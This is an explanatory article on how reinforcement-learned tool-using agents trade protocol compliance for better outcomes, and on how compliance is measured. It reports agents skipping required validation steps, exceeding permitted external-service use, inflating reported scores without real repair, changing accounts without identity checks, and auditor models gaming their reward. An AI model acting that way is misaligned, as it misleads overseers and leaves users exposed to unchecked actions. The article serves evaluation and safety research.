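# Protocol compliance and outcome quality in tool-using language model agents trained by reinforcement learning

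## What a tool protocol is and how an agent can do well while breaking it

A language model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools, such as a search engine, a database, a compiler or a circuit simulator. The people who deploy an agent often give it a protocol, which is a set of rules on which tools it must call, in what order and under what conditions. For example, a protocol might require the agent to check a customer's identity before issuing a refund, or to validate every design before simulating it. Many developers now train their agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results it gets. An agent trained this way may produce good results while skipping steps that the protocol requires. A high score on either compliance (how closely the agent followed the rules) or outcome quality (how good the final result is) therefore does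 not guarantee a high score on the other.

### Agents, traces and protocols

An agent runs in a loop. The model reads the task and the record of everything so far, writes some reasoning, and proposes a tool call. Software around the model executes the call and adds the result to the text the model reads on its next turn. The loop stops when the model gives a final answer or exhausts its budget. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records each call's tool name, arguments, result, and position in the sequence. The ordered list of these records is the trace.

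An agent can reach the same answer through very different traces. Elkoussy and Perez give the example of an agent that answers questions about a codebase. In one run it searches the code, opens the relevant file and answers from what it found. In the other it makes no retrieval calls and gives the same answer from memory. A grader that checks only answers marks both runs correct, although the second method fails without warning when the code differs from what the model has memorized.

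Protocols vary widely in size. One rule in *Agent World Model* (2026), a paper on synthetic practice environments for agents, is that the agent must call list_tools, which returns the available tools, exactly once and before anything else. In other protocols, the result of one call determines which call must come next. The rules that matter most here are validation steps, which are calls the agent must make as a check before it may take some other action. Sometimes a gate, a program outside the model, inspects each proposed call and blocks those that break the rules. Often there is no gate, and the protocol is only a paragraph in the agent's instructions.

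### Two ways to train an agent

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects demonstrations of the task done properly and adjusts the model to make it more likely to reproduce them. If every demonstration has a validate call before a simulate call, the model learns to do the same. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) write in *ToolRL* that most training for tool use has worked this way, and argue that it carries over poorly to unfamiliar tools. In their example, a model copied the phrase "but wait" from demonstrations of careful reasoning and still failed to reject a tool that did not fit the task.

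Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The model makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and the trainer adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. An outcome reward is a score that depends only on the final result. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained a model on mathematics and programming with a reward for correct answers and a requirement that it put its reasoning between tags. They did not otherwise constrain the reasoning, because they hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit the model. This freedom is much of the method's appeal, but it also means that a protocol may suffer, because an outcome reward does not depend on the steps. A trainer can score the steps too, with a process reward or penalty. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier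 is Good Enough*, note that checking the steps can give a stronger learning signal.

Many experiments on tool-using agents use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each task, the model makes a group of $G$ attempts (Guo and colleagues used 16), and each attempt $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. GRPO computes each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from $r_i$ and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

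$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a model makes four attempts at a mathematics problem, and one is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct attempt therefore has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four attempts were correct, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

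So an attempt only needs to be better than the attempts it is compared with, not good in absolute terms. *SLIC* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version for agents, in which every turn of an attempt shares the same advantage. If an attempt scores well, the update reinforces everything the agent did in it, including any turn where it left out a check.

### A circuit-tuning example

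For example, an agent might choose transistor sizes for an amplifier using two tools, `validate` and `simulate`. `validate` checks a candidate design against the design rules (for instance, that the factory can make transistors of that size) and returns pass or fail. `simulate` returns a performance score, where higher is better, and runs on any design, valid or not. The agent can make at most ten calls in total across both tools. The protocol's only rule is that every candidate must pass `validate` before the agent simulates it. The result of a run is its best simulated design, and the customer wants a score of at least 70.

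Here are two possible traces with invented scores. The labels c1 to c10 stand for candidate designs, all of which happen to satisfy the design rules.

| Call | Compliant run | Direct run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | validate(c1) → pass | simulate(c1) → 61 |
| 2 | simulate(c1) → 61 | simulate(c2) → 66 |
| 3 | validate(c2) → pass | simulate(c3) → 64 |
| 4 | simulate(c2) → 66 | simulate(c4) → 71 |
| 5 | validate(c3) → pass | simulate(c5) → 69 |
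| 6 | simulate(c3) → 64 | simulate(c6) → 68 |
| 7 | validate(c4) → pass | simulate(c7) → 74 |
| 8 | simulate(c4) → 71 | simulate(c8) → 70 |
| 9 | validate(c5) → pass | simulate(c9) → 78 |
| 10 | simulate(c5) → 69 | simulate(c10) → 73 |

The compliant run tests five designs and finishes with a score of 71, while the direct run tests ten and finishes with 78. The direct run would have some advantage even if the agent had no skill. If every design were a random draw from the same pool, the best of the fifteen would come from the direct run two times in three. Extra simulations are more useful to a competent agent because it reads each score before proposing the next design. Xu and colleagues trained a small model, first by supervised fine-tuning and then with GRPO, to tune real amplifier circuits in a simulator. Their main version met all four of its targets on 74.9% of tasks within four turns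 and on 87.1% within eight.

Validation can save resources by preventing wasted simulations, but only if the checks themselves use few resources. Let a validate call use $v$ units of resources, a simulate call use $s$, and a share $p$ of candidates be invalid. A compliant run uses $v + (1-p)s$ per candidate on average and a direct run uses $s$, so compliance uses less only if $v < ps$. In the example, both calls use the same amount, so the condition can never hold, and only the wording of the instructions keeps the agent from calling simulate directly. In the system that Xu and colleagues built, the model cannot skip the check. Software checks every proposed edit for format, for whether the agent may change that component, and for permitted range, and it rejects bad edits before any simulator call.

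### Compliance and results can come apart in both directions

Crossing the two measurements gives four kinds of run.

| | Good result | Poor result |
|---|---|---|
| **Compliant** | The agent validates and simulates five designs, and the best scores 71. | The agent validates and simulates five designs, and none reaches 70. |
| **Not compliant** | The agent simulates ten designs directly, and the best scores 78 and happens to be valid. | The agent simulates ten designs directly, and the winner has a transistor too small to manufacture. |

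A run that gets a good result by breaking the protocol is a non-compliant success. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call it "corrupt success". They rechecked runs by three language models on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. Of the runs that τ-bench had counted as successes, between 27% and 78% contained a violation. These figures are not rates of skipped steps, because the violations also include telling a customer something false about company policy and failing to answer a question. They also depend on the judgment of a language model, which assessed the runs.

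The closest documented match to the circuit example is *Compiler-R1* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which trained agents to choose the sequence of optimisations that a compiler applies to a program, aiming to leave as few instructions as possible. The protocol told the agent to propose a sequence and test it with a tool called instrcount. The agent was to call a second tool, which searches for a better sequence, only if the first sequence failed to beat the compiler's standard setting. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO, a model with 1.5 billion parameters followed the protocol on 83.36% of 335 test programs and beat the standard setting by 3.87% on average. A model with 3 billion parameters followed the protocol on only 45.56% (the paper's table has 42.61%) but beat the standard setting by 5.12%. Pan and colleagues explain that the larger model sometimes skipped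 instrcount and went straight to the search.

The protocol score also falls when the agent formats its output badly. Because Pan and colleagues do not count the skipped checks separately, a low score does not show how many checks the agent skipped. Besides rewarding outcomes, training gave 1.5 points for following a valid path, so the 3-billion-parameter model was breaking rules that its training rewarded it for following. A 7-billion-parameter model did best on both measures, with 96.71% on the protocol and an improvement of 8.46%, which shows that good results do not require lower protocol compliance.

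A compliant trace shows that the agent made the required calls, but it is much weaker evidence of what the agent will do when the task changes. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which ran language models through small text versions of classic safety tests, found a similar problem with a model that scored well on a hidden safety measure because it had misunderstood the environment.

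### What counts as a bypass

A bypass is a guarded action taken without its required validation step, whether or not the result is good. The term describes only the trace, not the agent's motive. Every call in the direct run above is a bypass.

An agent can also break the protocol by mistake. Suppose it means to check c4 but types c3 into the validate call, and then simulates c4. A strict checker will record a violation, since c4 never passed validation. But the agent did use a call on checking, and the slip gained it no extra simulations. Mistakes are harder to identify when the validate call is missing altogether, because an agent that lost track of the rule and an agent that learned to ignore it leave the same trace. Telling them apart takes experiments that vary the reward or the length of the procedure.

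Falsifying the score is more serious. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a model with GRPO on two kinds of task that show the difference. On one, the agent could exceed its permitted use of an outside service, and the unauthorised calls produced more real work. On the other, the agent could raise the score in a report without repairing the software it described, and after training the scores rose while actual repair fell. The direct circuit run is like the first kind because its score of 78 is a true measurement of a design that exists. An agent that edited the simulator's output file to read 78 would have nothing to deliver.

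An agent can also differ in style from the compliant trace above without breaking a rule, for example by validating five designs in a row and then simulating all five. But a strictly worded rule can make a difference in style a violation. The rule in *Agent World Model* forbids looking at the tool catalogue a second time, even when this does little harm. A count of violations is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the purpose of the rules.

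### Why agents skip steps, and whether it matters

One explanation is that training will favour breaking a rule if doing so earns more reward than any way of keeping it, and Shen builds tasks with that property. Another is that long procedures are hard to carry out, so agents lose their place and drop steps. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026), a paper on agents that improve prompts, lists a similar risk among its limitations, since nothing enforces its written protocol and weaker models might stray from it. If reward is the cause, agents should skip even a short, easy check when skipping it earns more reward, whereas if difficulty is the cause, skipping should increase with the length of the procedure and decrease as models become more capable.

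People also disagree about whether skipping a check is a fault when the result is good. Elkoussy and Perez hold that in many settings, following the procedure is part of being correct. For example, they count a medical agent as wrong if it omits a required check for contraindications (conditions that would make a treatment unsafe for the patient), even if its recommendation is right. Someone who only wants a good amplifier could reply that c9 would have passed validate anyway, and that following the rule would have lost the agent seven points.

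## How compliance and outcome are measured on the same run

An evaluator gives each run two scores, one for compliance, based on the trace, and one for outcome, based on the final result. The evaluator can therefore measure compliance without first deciding whether it matters. The outcome score is usually easier to produce, since most benchmarks include a test of the final answer. To score compliance, someone has to turn the protocol into rules that a program or a language model can check against the trace.

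### Turning a protocol into a score

Elkoussy and Perez write their rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for order in time to ordinary logic. G means "at every point from now on" and F means "now or at some later point", so G(search → F cite) requires a citation after every search. A third operator, W, means roughly "unless and until". With it, the validation rule from the circuit example is

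$$\forall c:\ \neg\,\mathrm{simulate}(c)\ \mathsf{W}\ \mathrm{passed}(c)$$

The agent may simulate a design c only after c has passed validation.

It is easy to write a weaker rule by accident. AgentLTL's ready-made condition Before(validate, simulate) compares only the first call to each tool, so an agent that validated c1 and then simulated nine designs, eight of them unchecked, would satisfy it. Another condition, InstanceBefore, can compare the third validate call with the third simulate call, but it does not test whether the two calls concern the same design.

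Each rule $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and the compliance score is one minus the weight of the violated rules divided by the weight of all the rules:

$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{violated}} w_i}{\sum_{i} w_i}$$

Suppose the circuit protocol has three written rules. Every design must pass validation before simulation (weight 3), the agent may make at most ten calls (weight 1), and it must finish by submitting a design (weight 1). If both runs in the earlier table ended with a submission, the compliant run scores 1, and the direct run, which breaks only the validation rule, scores 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

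The 0.4 depends on how the evaluator divides up the rules. As written, the validation rule is either kept or broken, so a run that skips one check out of five also scores 0.4. The evaluator could instead write a separate rule for each design and split the weight of 3 equally among them. A run that skips one check then loses 0.6 of the total weight of 5 and scores 0.88. That looks close to full compliance, even if the agent submits the one design it didn't check.

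In their benchmark, Elkoussy and Perez generate the rules automatically from a reference solution to each task and sort them into six layers.

| Layer | What the rules check | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | The agent takes the prescribed branch and avoids the forbidden one | 2.0 |
| L2 | Arguments that come straight from the prompt | 1.5 |
| L3 | The order of the whole sequence of calls | 4.0 |
| L4 | The order of particular pairs of calls | 3.0 |
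| L5 | How many times the agent calls each tool | 3.0 |
| L6 | Exact arguments, including values computed from earlier results | 1.0 |

Layers L3 to L5 account for about 73% of the total weight. L6 has a low weight because one early arithmetic error makes every later argument wrong, which would otherwise sharply lower the score. A validation step belongs in L4.

The layers are worth reporting separately because the average can hide a weak one. In Elkoussy and Perez's comparison of seven models, the model with the highest average, 0.909, passed only 62% of its L3 checks. L3 is also the layer most likely to penalise harmless differences in style, such as validating all the designs before simulating any when the reference solution alternates between the two steps.

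### Which rules a program can check during the run

A program can stop a violation only if it can tell from a partial trace that a rule would be broken and that nothing the agent did later could repair it. Under the validation rule, for example, simulating c4 when it has not passed would be a permanent violation, so a gate can refuse the call when the agent proposes it. A gate can also enforce the ten-call limit by refusing an eleventh call.

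For the rule about submitting a design, however, a checker has to wait for the finished trace, because the agent might still submit at any point before the end. The same is true of G(search → F cite). But if that rule has a deadline, such as requiring the citation within three calls of the search, a checker can decide as soon as the third call has passed.

A gate also affects what an evaluator should count. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with formal knowledge and policies, counts a violation only when a forbidden action took effect, and logs rejected requests separately. This is reasonable for judging harm, but an agent that proposed ten unvalidated simulations behind a perfect gate would have no violations. Anyone studying what the agent learned in training also needs the number of attempts.

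### Joint statistics

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs. It succeeds on 60, complies on 45, and does both on 35.

| | Success | Failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compliant** | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| **Not compliant** | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The success rate is 60% and the compliance rate is 45%. The strict pass rate, which counts only runs that are both successful and compliant, is 35%. Of the successful runs, 25 out of 60, or 42%, break a rule.

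Calculating the last two figures requires both scores for each run. If we knew only that 60 runs succeeded and 45 complied, the overlap could be anything from 5 to 45 runs, and the share of successes that break a rule could be anywhere from 25% to 92%. The full table also shows that compliance and success tend to occur together, since 78% of compliant runs succeed and only 45% of non-compliant runs do. This does not show that compliance causes success, because some tasks may be easier both to complete and to carry out within the rules.

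AutoOntologyBench calls the strict pass rate "valid task success rate", and *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergency procedures, calls it "safety-gated success rate". *AeroCopilotBench* also reports the share of runs that are safe but incomplete (10% in the example). Compliant failures are worth tracking because an agent can comply by doing very little. When Elkoussy and Perez told models to answer questions about code only from retrieved evidence, more answers passed their evidence rule, but for the larger models most of the gain came from refusals, which pass because they contain nothing to check.

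All of these statistics need a yes-or-no verdict on compliance, so the evaluator has to choose a cut-off. Usually, a run counts as compliant only if it breaks no rule. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work under long written policies, defends this choice by arguing that in practice a workflow with one violated control has failed. But the strict pass rate falls as the list of requirements grows, so rates from protocols of different lengths are not comparable. HANDBOOK.md tasks have between 3 and 27 criteria. If an agent met each one 95% of the time, independently, it would pass about 86% of the shortest tasks and 25% of the longest.

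### Optimisation tasks

In a task like circuit tuning, a pass mark of 70 discards most of the information in the score. Evaluators therefore also report the gap to the best known value. When higher is better,

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{best known} - \text{achieved}}{\text{best known}}$$

If the best known amplifier scores 80, the compliant run's 71 leaves a gap of 11.25% and the direct run's 78 leaves a gap of 2.5%. *FrontierOR* (2026), which tests optimisation programs written by language models, measures the gap against solutions from Gurobi, a commercial solver, and the gap is negative when the model's program does better. Part of the compliant run's gap comes from the checks, since validation used half of its calls. Comparing the compliant run's score with the best score any agent reached in five simulations would separate the effect of the checks from the agent's skill.

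Averaging the gap over compliant runs only can reverse a comparison between agents. Suppose two agents each attempt 20 easy tasks and 80 hard ones. Agent A complies on all of them, with an average gap of 2% on the easy tasks and 10% on the hard ones. Agent B complies only on the easy tasks, with an average gap of 3%. Over compliant runs, A's average gap is 8.4% and B's is 3%, so B appears much better. But A did better on the easy tasks, and its overall average is worse only because it also complied on the hard ones.

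The same problem arises when evaluators average over valid solutions. *ConstraintBench* (2026), which tests language models on solving optimisation problems directly, reports optimality gaps only for solutions that satisfy all the constraints. In crew assignment and project planning, the models produced too few valid solutions to judge their quality. In facility location, 85% of solutions were valid and none was optimal, with a median gap of 9.41%. These results concern the validity of answers rather than the compliance of steps, but the averages are calculated in the same way.

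One remedy is to keep the failures in the denominator. FrontierOR reports the share of all large cases in which the program returned a valid solution within 1% of Gurobi's, so an invalid solution counts as a miss. *HeuriGym* (2025), another optimisation benchmark, combines average quality over valid solutions with yield, the share of solutions that are valid. In its simplest form the combination is a harmonic mean:

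$$\text{QYI} = \frac{2 \times \text{quality} \times \text{yield}}{\text{quality} + \text{yield}}$$

If quality is one minus the gap and yield is the compliance rate, the index is 0.96 for agent A and 0.33 for agent B. HeuriGym sensibly also reports quality and yield separately, because readers can't tell from an index of 0.33 which of the two is low. For agents that skip checks, the most informative comparison is probably between the gaps on compliant and non-compliant runs of the same tasks.

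### What outcome-only scoring missed

The most direct test is to plant a skipped step and check whether the grader detects it. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) applied this test to traces from medical agents. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of all planted faults, but it accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a laboratory check.

The benchmark τ-bench also counts some runs as successes despite violations. Cao and colleagues found that between 27% and 78% of its recorded successes contained one. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, covers task success, efficiency, the quality of the interaction with the customer, and procedural integrity. It then uses six yes-or-no gates to decide whether a success stands. Four concern integrity: the agent's actions must follow the policy, its statements about the policy must be true, its claims about what it did must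 match its tool calls, and the data it reports must match what the tools returned. The other two require the agent to respect the customer's stated wishes and answer direct questions. The method multiplies the success score by all six gates, so one failure reduces it to zero.

Gating changed the ranking of the models on the shop tasks. GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58%, Mistral-Large-3's from 68% to 16%, and Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 61% to 27%, which moved Kimi ahead of Mistral. GPT-5's consistency fell further, from 58% of tasks completed on all four attempts to 24% when all four also had to be free of violations.

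Cao and colleagues read all 131 of the airline successes that their judge had rejected, and agreed with the judge on about 94% to 95% of them. This shows that the rejections were mostly correct, but not how many violations the judge missed, since they read only rejected cases. Actions against the policy, the category that would include a skipped check, made up 24% to 35% of the errors, depending on the model.

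In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) present AgentPex, which uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions and then judge the trace against them. They ran it on traces from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one rule in 48 of 58 runs (83%) that earned a perfect reward. This rate is less alarming given that most violations across all of Claude's runs, successful or not (449 of 723), consisted of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which rarely affects the result.

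Other violations were closer to a bypass. Claude did arithmetic without the calculator tool 11 times when the rules required it. The model o4-mini changed customers' accounts without checking their identity 7 times, although this count covers all of its runs, not only those with a perfect reward. AgentPex also recorded 30 cases in which Claude did not confirm a change after making it. These are weaker evidence because, in the worked example, the missing check came from a plan that a language model had predicted for the task, and an agent can depart from such a plan without breaking a written rule.

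Sharma and colleagues combine their scores differently from AgentLTL, taking a weighted average but capping it at the lowest score on any critical category, so high scores elsewhere cannot offset a serious failure. If the validation rule were critical and scored 0, the direct circuit run would score 0 instead of 0.4. They also report that the extraction step can place one instruction in two categories, so the agent can be penalized twice for a single mistake, a problem they have not solved.

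A violation may also mean that the agent knew what to do but did it in the wrong form. *MAVEN* (Ghugarkar, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) handles this case in a benchmark of mathematics and physics problems. The model must do all its calculations through tools and may make only one call per response. If it makes two calls at once, or writes something like a tool call in ordinary prose, the evaluator flags the run. The evaluator may then reconstruct the calls the model seems to have intended, which preserves evidence about ability, but it does not count a reconstructed run as a clean success, and any accuracy figure based on reconstruction is secondary. The results also show how generous partial credit can be, since the paper's own system averaged 95.1 out of 100 on the judge's rubric but solved only 71% of the problems.

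The share of successes that break a rule varies widely between these evaluations. In the clinical work, a checker flagged only 9 of the 587 unaltered runs that the grader had accepted, or 1.5%. Much of the difference probably comes from the rules. AgentPex extracted 68 rules about output and 36 about the order of actions for the airline tasks alone. The outcome test matters too. Yu (2026) points out in *Policy-Verified Self-Training* that a separate compliance check adds little where success already implies compliance. For example, the outcome test will catch a forbidden refund that leaves the database in the wrong state, but not a skipped identity check when the customer is genuine.

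### Fixed rules and language-model judges

AgentLTL applies fixed rules in code, while AgentPex and Cao and colleagues rely mainly on language models as judges. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a paper on dividing checks between the two, reports that a coded check takes microseconds and a judge takes seconds. AgentPex needs about nine model calls per trace, which take 139 seconds and cost about $0.019. At that price 10,000 traces cost $190, so for anyone who wants to check each action before it happens, the delay is probably a bigger obstacle than the money. The drawback of fixed rules is that an expert has to write them.

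Judges can detect more kinds of violation than code can. Code can check that a validate call came first, but it is hard to write code that detects whether an agent misdescribed a refund policy. In the clinical tests, the rule checker caught 71% of the planted faults and a majority vote of judges caught 87%. Together they caught 97%, so each found faults that the other missed.

The two also make different mistakes. A fixed rule gives the same verdict every time, even when it is wrong. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested a rule that required a set sequence of calls. The rule caught all 50 planted cases of a wrong tool and raised no false alarms on clean reference runs, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 real agent runs that the task's own checker had passed. Yu found another kind of false alarm in tests that use hidden text to try to hijack the agent. Of 71 successful runs containing a forbidden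 call, 26 contained one that the user had asked for.

Judges do worst when a rule depends on the whole trace. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared judges with human annotators on 200 samples from coding agents. The judges agreed well with the annotators on local questions, such as whether the agent had read a file, but had trouble with instructions that required tracking every action through a long trace.

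*PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst result for a judge. Its flight-booking agent had 20 policies, and a judge checked four of them. On 207 cases with an agreed human label, the judge matched the humans only 39.6% of the time. It reported violations in 77% of cases, while the humans found them in 20%. One of the four policies required the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking, which is much like a validation step. Every violation the judge reported on that policy was false. The judge had given the same answer on more than 90% of repeated calls, so its consistency did not indicate accuracy. Code can test the confirmation rule directly, and the team later replaced the judge with code for all four policies.

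High agreement can also mislead. Elkoussy and Perez used a judge and a fixed rule to check whether each answer rested on evidence the agent had retrieved, and the two agreed on 77.6% of traces. But the judge approved only 6.4% of answers and the rule 20.9%, and two raters who approved answers at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.09.

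An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them, and *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on judges of agents that handle transactions, argues that reported quality should include such a correction. If a judge flags a share $q$ of runs, catches a share $s$ of real violations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean runs, the true rate of violations is

$$\frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

For the flight-booking judge, $q$ is 0.768, $s$ is 0.905 and $f$ is 0.733, which gives 0.20, the rate the humans found. The match is automatic here because all the numbers come from the same sample. On new runs the correction would be unreliable, because $s$ and $f$ are so close that a small error in either changes the result a lot. If $f$ were really 0.70, the same calculation would give 0.33. This judge is too inaccurate to correct and needs replacing.

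Code is better for checking a rule such as "validate before you simulate", because the trace contains everything needed to decide whether the agent followed it. Model judges are useful for rules about meaning, provided someone has compared them with human labels on the same kind of task.

### What a trained auditor adds

Fixed rules and judges can detect a violation only if the run includes a situation where it could occur. For example, an agent that never books a flight will have a perfect record on a rule requiring confirmation before booking. Mishra and colleagues address this by training an auditor, a language model that plays the customer and earns reward for drawing out violations. The auditor sees only the conversation, while a separate set of checks uses the full trace. The auditor's reward shrinks when it draws out another violation of the same policy, which encourages it to look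 for violations of other policies.

The best trained auditors had 4 billion parameters and exposed violations of 12 of the 20 policies in 50 conversations, or 11 when code did all the scoring. An untrained auditor with 30 billion parameters exposed violations of 7, and a fixed set of scripted conversations exposed violations of 1. The scripts matched the trained auditor only when their writers knew in advance what would trigger each policy.

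Training has a less clear advantage over a 30-billion-parameter model that simply played a cooperative customer and tried to complete its booking. Under the same code-based scoring, that model exposed violations of 12 policies, one more than the best trained auditor. It got further into the booking process, where some of the rules first apply, while the trained auditors seldom did. In the trained auditors' conversations, over 90% of the agent's tool calls were searches, and the agent made at most three bookings in each set of 50 conversations. The confirmation rule therefore went almost untested, and the agent's clean record on it is weak evidence that it follows the rule. A compliance rate should come with the number of times the agent reached the action the rule governs.

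The auditors could also game their own reward. As Mishra and colleagues trained one with GRPO, the judge's reports of unconfirmed booking changes rose from 133 to 302, and the coded check verified none of them.

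## The view that outcome rewards teach agents to skip checks

If an agent gets more reward when it skips a check, reinforcement learning will teach it to skip the check, regardless of its instructions. Shen makes the most complete case for this view in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, which defines exactly when breaking a rule increases reward, builds tasks where it does, and trains a model on them with and without a penalty.

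### When breaking a rule pays

Let $V_c$ be the highest reward that any compliant run can earn on a task, and $V_s$ the highest reward that any rule-breaking run can earn. Shen requires two things of every task. At least one compliant run must complete it with an acceptable reward, and the best rule-breaking run must earn more than the best compliant one:

$$V_c < V_s$$

Without the first condition, a violation might only show that the job was impossible within the rules. When both hold, the agent can follow the rules and still do what the customer asked, but it earns more reward by breaking them.

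In Shen's main example, the API task, the agent has a set of computing jobs and a deadline. It can run a job on its own machine or send it to an external service, and its instructions limit how many requests it may send. Nothing enforces this limit, so an agent that exceeds it can complete more work than any agent that respects it.

$V_c$ can be hard to calculate exactly because it requires finding the best of all compliant runs. Shen uses an upper bound instead. For the API task, he computes this bound by ignoring some practical constraints, such as dependencies between jobs, while keeping the deadline and the request limit. If a rule-breaking run using the agent's own tools receives more reward than the bound, then breaking the rule certainly yields more reward than the best compliant run on that task.

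The circuit example meets the second condition only on average. A compliant agent could happen to try the best possible design first and do as well as any direct run. But ten simulations usually find a better design than five, and training depends on the runs the agent actually makes.

The incentive to skip validation also depends on the form of the reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for any amplifier that scores at least 70 and 0 otherwise. The compliant run, which scored 71, and the direct run, which scored 78, then receive the same reward, so this pair gives the agent no reason to skip validation. On harder amplifiers, five simulations are often too few to reach 70, so the agent again has a reason to skip it.

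In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to explain the decisions of access-control rules. One version of the reward depended only on whether the model named the right decision, which it almost always did. In 137 of 150 training steps, all the attempts earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing. The accuracy of the reasons it cited, which did not affect this reward, fell from 0.731 to 0.714, a change smaller than the margin of error. An outcome reward that every run already earns therefore neither pushes an agent to skip a check nor helps preserve the check.

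### How large a penalty must be

Suppose the trainer subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every run that breaks a rule. The best compliant run still earns $V_c$, and the best rule-breaking run now earns $V_s - \lambda$. The compliant run is better if $V_c > V_s - \lambda$, which rearranges to

$$\lambda > V_s - V_c$$

The penalty for breaking a rule must be larger than what the agent can gain by breaking it. If the two are equal, the best run that breaks the rule earns the same reward as the best run that follows it.

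The gain from breaking the rules can be small. In one of Shen's tasks, which involves releasing billing software, the best compliant run earns 0.87, and a run that makes unauthorised requests and submits out-of-date test evidence earns 0.91. The penalty there must exceed 0.04, or somewhat more if a higher-scoring rule-breaking run exists. Shen used a penalty of 1 throughout, so his experiments show that a large penalty works but do not test the threshold.

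A bonus for compliance has the same effect as a penalty for violations. The 3-billion-parameter compiler agent often broke its protocol despite a 1.5-point bonus for following it. The incentive explanation therefore fits this agent only if skipping the test gained it more than 1.5 points elsewhere in the reward.

The threshold also assumes that the checker is always right. If it catches a share $s$ of violations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean runs, breaking the rule raises the expected penalty by only $\lambda(s - f)$, so the condition becomes

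$$\lambda > \frac{V_s - V_c}{s - f}$$

If skipping a check raises an agent's reward by 0.20, a penalty must exceed 0.20 to deter it, assuming the judge that detects skipped checks makes no errors. With the error rates of the flight-booking judge that Mishra and colleagues tested, the penalty must exceed 1.16, and most compliant runs would be penalized too.

Shen's penalty is also the same size whether a run breaks the rules once or ten times. This makes it simple to apply, but an agent that has already skipped one check gets no further penalty for skipping the rest.

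### The circuit example in GRPO

The threshold compares the best possible runs, but GRPO scores each run relative to the others in its group. Suppose the trainer converts amplifier scores into rewards between 0 and 1, and the agent makes four attempts at one amplifier. Two are compliant and receive 0.70 each, and two bypass validation and receive 0.90 each. The mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.10, so each compliant run has an advantage of (0.70 − 0.80)/0.10 = −1 and each bypassing run +1. The update makes the agent more likely to bypass validation, even though all four runs were reasonably good.

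The table repeats the calculation with penalties of different sizes.

| Penalty | Reward, compliant | Reward, bypassing | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage, compliant | Advantage, bypassing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −1 | +1 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | −1 | +1 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 | +1 | −1 |

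A penalty of 0.30 reverses the signs of the advantages. A penalty of 0.10 halves the difference in reward but does not change the advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which also halves. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two, this division always leaves only the sign of the difference.

Real scores in larger groups vary more than those in the table, so a small penalty has some effect. If the compliant runs earn 0.62 and 0.78 and the bypassing runs earn 0.82 and 0.98, the averages are still 0.70 and 0.90. The bypassing runs then have an average advantage of +0.78 without a penalty, +0.53 with a penalty of 0.10, and −0.53 with a penalty of 0.30. With a penalty below the threshold, the agent still learns the shortcut, but more slowly.

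A penalty above the threshold can also fail if the agent is bad at complying. Suppose the best compliant run would earn 0.70, but the agent's compliant attempts so far earn only 0.50. After a penalty of 0.30, the bypassing runs earn 0.60, so training still favours them.

Rare bypasses get the largest individual rewards. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the advantages when there are only two levels of reward. If a share $p$ of runs earns the higher one, then

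$$A_{\text{high}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{low}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

If one run in 16 bypasses validation and earns more than the others, its advantage is +3.87 and each other run's is −0.26, whether the bypass earned 0.20 more or 0.01 more.

The agent may adopt the shortcut only gradually. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that with two levels of reward, the update from a group is largest when the runs split evenly between them. Other things being equal, a group with one bypass in 16 runs produces an update about half as large as an even split does. The agent also has to try the shortcut before GRPO can reinforce it. If 5% of runs bypass validation and each group has eight runs, about 66% of groups contain no bypass, and the agent learns nothing about the shortcut from them.

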